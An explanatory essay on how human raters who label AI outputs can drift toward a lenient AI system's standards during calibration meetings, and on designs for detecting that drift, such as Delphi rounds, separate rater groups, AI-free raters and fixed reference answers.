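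In the earlier example, ten raters meet every month and two of them use a lenient AI. In their first scores, the other eight accept 60 answers before the first meeting, 61.5 before the second and about 62.9 before the third, while the same two people start higher each time. An analyst could see from these first scores, but not from the agreed verdicts, that the eight are following the two. This works only if the cases are equally hard each month, and it can't identify the source of a shift that all ten raters make at once.

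Calibration mostly takes up raters' time. Sayyad and colleagues estimate that a trained rater needs six to eight minutes to score a five-minute call on all eight qualities. At that rate, their three raters would have spent a little under two hours in total on the five calibration calls.

First scores are independent only if raters can't see one another's. One call-center quality tool hides participants' scores from each other while they work and doesn't let them change a score after submitting it. A manager then compares the scores and sets the reference score. But if the manager removes a participant from an open session, the software drops that person's scores from the report and all calculations. A company looking for drift should keep those scores, because the removed participant may have been the one who disagreed.

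Hiding scores would have prevented what Elliott saw at the exam board, where markers rewrote their marks after a hint from their team leader, but it doesn't stop raters from guessing what the person checking them wants. In *Measuring the Reliability of Observational Data* (1973), observers recorded disruptive behavior while two assessors checked their work. When the observers knew who one of the assessors was, they agreed with that person more than with the other, apparently because they had adjusted their criteria. When the checks were secret, they agreed much less with both.

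### Anonymous rounds with written reasons

The Delphi method moves the discussion into writing. The RAND Corporation designed it in the 1950s to get better forecasts from experts than an ordinary meeting would produce. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, list four defining features: participants are anonymous to one another, they answer in several rounds, a facilitator reports the group's answers between rounds, and the final answer is an average.

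Eight raters could calibrate in three rounds. On Monday each of them scores ten hard cases from 1 to 7 and writes two sentences of reasons for each. On Tuesday the facilitator sends everyone the median scores and all the reasons, without names, and the raters score the cases again. After a third round, the median becomes the agreed score. The company keeps the records from all three rounds, with names attached.

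Delphi has a good record on questions with checkable answers. Rowe and Wright count 12 studies in which Delphi groups were more accurate than the average of people who never interacted, two in which they were less accurate, and two ties. They also count five studies in which Delphi groups were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups, one in which they were less accurate, and one tie. *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), an earlier review, gives nearly the same counts but finds no consistent advantage over other structured methods. In one of these, the nominal group technique, people talk between rounds but give their final judgments alone. A company that wants its raters to talk could use that technique.

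These results may not carry over to labeling. Many of the studies used students and a simplified procedure. Some asked about facts that can be looked up, such as the diameter of Jupiter, but raters have no such answer to check when they judge whether a chatbot's reply is too blunt.

Sharing reasons seems to matter more than sharing averages. In a 1996 experiment, Rowe and Wright gave some participants the group's average, some the others' reasons, and some nothing, then asked them all to answer again. People who saw reasons changed their answers less often, but their changes tended to improve accuracy. The other two groups made larger changes, which did not tend to improve accuracy. Rowe and Wright conclude that people respond less to informational influence than to normative influence but benefit more from it.

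Delphi's final scores can hide as much drift as an agreed verdict does, because answers usually converge over the rounds. Only the first round shows how far apart the raters were. Rowe and Wright warn against adding rounds to force a consensus when people have fundamental reasons for disagreeing. Anonymity also makes it harder for raters to notice that several colleagues have taken their arguments from the same chatbot, though a facilitator who knows who wrote what might spot the similar wording.

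The method is slow, and people tend to drop out after each round. Rowe and Wright suggest groups of 5 to 20 people and about three rounds. In one study they cite, accuracy rose until the third round and then fell, and in another it improved until the fourth. *BARD* (2020) describes a system for group reasoning that uses a faster variant called real-time Delphi, which has no fixed rounds. Participants answer, see what others wrote and revise whenever they like. The company would have to save each person's first answer before showing them anyone else's.

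### Written explanations in place of a meeting

Another option is to replace the meeting with a write-up of each disputed case, in which the project lead gives the verdict and the arguments on both sides. Raters read it alone, so they don't persuade one another, and two raters who have shifted toward an AI system remain outliers whom a supervisor can find.

The psychology examiners in the Raikes experiment, who received written explanations and a phone call, marked essays about as accurately without a meeting as with one. A company could test whether the same is true of its own raters at its next guideline update by following Raczynski (2014), who randomly assigned 66 scorers of a statewide writing test to train either alone at their own pace or in a group. All 66 then scored the same 50 essays, which experts had also scored.

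The weak point is the lead, who writes the explanations. If the lead's judgment has shifted, the explanations spread the shift to every rater at once, with no meeting where someone could object. A comment period before a ruling takes effect would restore some of the chance to object, but it would add work for the lead, who would already be answering questions one at a time.

### Small groups that calibrate separately

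A company can also divide its raters into small groups that hold their own meetings, then have every group score some of the same cases. *Your comments are meaner than your score* (Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, 2017) shows how much this comparison can reveal in grant funding. The researchers recruited 42 experienced reviewers for the US National Institutes of Health and put them in four panels, which worked from one pool of 25 real applications. Each application in a panel had three assigned reviewers, and scores ran from 1 (best) to 9 on the agency's scale.

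Discussion shrank the gap between the highest and lowest of the three reviewers' scores within each panel from about two points to about one. But across the 12 applications that at least two panels discussed, the range of the panels' average scores grew from 0.7 points to 1.3, an increase on the edge of statistical significance. On one application, three panels started at 2.0, 2.7 and 3.3 and ended at 2.0, 2.7 and 5.0.

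The videos show how a panel can develop its own standard. In one meeting, all three assigned reviewers had announced a 4 when the chair called that "a very high score" for an application with such serious problems. All three changed to 5. A panel whose chair made no such remark might have stayed at 4.

Each panel would have looked well calibrated on its own, and only the comparison showed that they disagreed. But the panels diverged within a single meeting, so a gap between groups doesn't prove that one of them has drifted over time. It helps to compare totals over many cases as well as single cases, because differences on individual cases partly cancel out in the totals. The four panels had started out about equally strict on average.

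The comparison also depends on who sets the reference answers. Baird, Meadows and colleagues (2017), in *Rater Accuracy and Training Group Effects in Expert and Supervisor-Based Monitoring Systems*, studied 567 markers of English A-level exams, who trained in 110 teams of about five. When the principal examiner set the correct marks, a marker's team accounted for 16% of the otherwise unexplained variation in accuracy, and differences between markers in the same team accounted for only 6%. On a second set of papers, where team supervisors set the correct marks, the variance between teams was less than half as large and the variance within teams was almost twice as large. The supervisors could see the marks they were checking, and they had led the discussions in which their teams formed their habits. Measured against their own supervisors' marks, the teams therefore looked more alike than they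 were. The study measured how far marks were from the reference, not in which direction, so it can't show whether a team was lenient or harsh.

### Four groups of five

An invented example shows what separate groups can and can't detect. Twenty raters form four groups of five. Each month all 20 score one shared set of 100 answers, which can be new if they are similar to last month's. Everyone accepts 60 at first. Two raters in group 1 use an AI system that accepts 75, and each month they move halfway toward its standard, as in the earlier example. Each group then meets and adopts its average.

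Two-fifths of group 1 close half the gap each month, so the group as a whole closes a fifth of it. After t months it has moved

15 × (1 − 0.8ᵗ)

points, which is 3 after one month and about 10 after five. The other three groups stay at 60. The table compares this with two other arrangements after five months.

| Arrangement | Group 1 accepts | Groups 2–4 accept | Gap | Average of all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
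| Separate groups, two AI users in group 1 | 70.1 | 60 | 10.1 | 62.5 |
| One meeting for all 20, two AI users | 63.4 | 63.4 | 0 | 63.4 |
| Separate groups, two AI users in every group | 70.1 | 70.1 | 0 | 70.1 |

In the first arrangement, a supervisor sees that, given the same answers, group 1 accepts ten more than any other group. She doesn't need old cases or old scores to notice this. Separate meetings also limit the shift, because the average of all 20 raters can rise by at most 3.75 points, while with a single meeting it would eventually rise by 15.

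The third arrangement has eight AI users instead of two. All four groups have moved ten points and agree perfectly, so comparing them does not reveal the drift.

Even in the first arrangement, a supervisor might not notice the 3-point gap after one month, since groups differ by a few points anyway. She also can't tell from the gap which group is right. If three groups had AI users, the fourth would look too strict. She would have to read the answers the groups disagree on and find out how each group works.

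At three minutes an answer, 20 raters would need 100 hours a month to score all 100 shared cases, so a company would probably use a smaller set and accept a less precise comparison. The shared cases may also lead to more accurate verdicts if the company averages those of separate groups, as Navajas and colleagues found with their audience in Buenos Aires.

### Raters kept away from AI, and raters kept out of meetings

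If every group uses the same AI, the company needs some raters who work without it. It can give a few people a rating screen without AI suggestions or critiques, ask them not to consult a chatbot, and have them score the shared cases. In the third arrangement, they would still accept 60 answers while everyone else accepted 70. Schroeder and colleagues could measure the effect of GPT-4's suggestions only because other people had labeled the same quotes without them.

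These raters must also stay out of meetings with colleagues who use AI. In the example, three of the five people in each group never use the AI, but they still end up at 70. The AI-free raters could meet as a fifth group or not meet at all.

Some raters can skip the meetings but otherwise work as usual, with the same guidelines. If the ratings of those who attend drift away from the ratings of those who don't, the meetings are a likely cause. If both groups' ratings drift together, the company should look at the guidelines, the AI tools or the answers being rated. A rater who uses no AI and attends no meetings is a good baseline, but comparing against that rater can't show whether AI or the meetings caused a difference.

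A handful of raters gives only a rough comparison. Suppose each rater's standards typically move by 6 points over a few months for reasons particular to that rater. The average of four such raters then typically moves by 3 points, so a 10-point gap would stand out but a 3-point gap would not. The company also can't see what raters look up on their phones. Reading AI answers all day may shift the standards of even the AI-free raters. If the guidelines are rewritten to match shifted verdicts, they will also shift the standards of raters who skip the meetings.

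### Reference answers that a meeting cannot edit

A fixed set of reference answers can reveal a shift that every rater shares. Before regular calibration starts, people outside the rater groups choose perhaps 100 cases and decide the verdict for each. Raters may dispute a verdict in a meeting, but they can't change it. If the company decides a verdict was wrong, it adds a dated new version and keeps the old one. Testing programs get a similar check by rescoring old papers, and Pier and colleagues suggest that all panels in a field score a set of standard applications as a benchmark.

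In the third arrangement, such a set would show that raters who once accepted 60 of the cases now accept 70. It wouldn't show whether they have become too lenient or have learned that the old verdicts were too strict, so someone has to read the ten cases that changed. The set also misses any shift in how raters judge kinds of answers that didn't exist when the company built it.

Raters shouldn't know which cases belong to the set. *Effects of instructional set and experimental influence on observer reliability* reports a laboratory experiment in which observers became less reliable once training ended and real data collection began. In the group that had spot checks, reliability was higher on check days than just before or after. A company that announces its checks therefore measures how raters work when they are being careful. It should mix the fixed cases into ordinary work, a few at a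 time, because a rater who recognizes a case may repeat the old verdict from memory and hide some of the drift.

### Objections to keeping raters apart

Raters who don't calibrate together will treat similar cases differently. In the first arrangement, group 1 accepts ten answers that the other groups reject, and a user's answer may be judged by either standard. The application that scored 2.0 in one of Pier and colleagues' panels and 5.0 in another might win funding from only one of them. The company can limit the problem by keeping only a few raters apart and using their scores to measure drift, while calibrated raters handle the ordinary work. It can also assign cases to groups at random, so that no kind of answer always goes to the lenient group. Consistency should probably come first when a single verdict decides something important for someone, such as whether to close an account.

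Isolated raters also miss real corrections. If one rater discovers that an AI agent's log shows whether it sent an email, everyone should know by the next morning. A company can send such facts to all its raters in writing and let the separate groups decide only matters of interpretation. But someone has to decide which points are facts and which are interpretation, and a lead who has come to prefer confident answers may sincerely believe that accepting them is a correction.

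Clients may read lower agreement as lower quality, so a labeling company that reports a kappa of 0.5 may lose work to one that reports 0.8. The company could report agreement before and after discussion, both within and between groups. In Pier and colleagues' study, Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement score that works for any number of raters, rose from 0.09 to 0.55 within the panels after discussion but fell from 0.23 to 0.10 between them. A client who saw only the within-panel figures would think that the scores had become much more reliable. Low agreement can still mean poor work, though, because independent raters also disagree when the guidelines are vague or the raters are careless.

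Raters who work alone have less support. Exam markers in Greatorex and colleagues' survey valued their coordination meetings, and people who judge violent or distressing material may need colleagues even more. A company can still hold meetings about workload, tools and upsetting content, and can let raters discuss cases after they have recorded their independent scores. Conversations about work will sometimes turn into calibration, but forbidding them would be unkind and hard to enforce. It is better to accept some contact among most raters and strictly separate only a small group who have agreed to it and can turn to a supervisor for help.

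| Design | Shift it can reveal | Shift it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored first scores | A few raters pulling the others | The source of a shift all raters make at once | Scoring before each meeting |
| Hidden peer scores | Differences that early hints would erase | Raters guessing what the lead wants | Waiting until everyone has scored |
| Delphi rounds | Differences in the first round | Several raters using one chatbot | Several days and a facilitator |
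| Written explanations | Individual outliers | A shift in the person who writes them | The lead's time, fewer objections |
| Separate groups | A shift in some groups | The same shift in every group | Many shared cases |
| Raters without AI | A shift from AI tools | A shift from reading AI answers | Extra raters, rules that are hard to enforce |
| Raters outside meetings | A shift that meetings spread | A shift written into the guidelines | Less consistent verdicts, less support |
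| Fixed reference answers | A shift that all raters share | A shift on new kinds of cases | Building and protecting the set |
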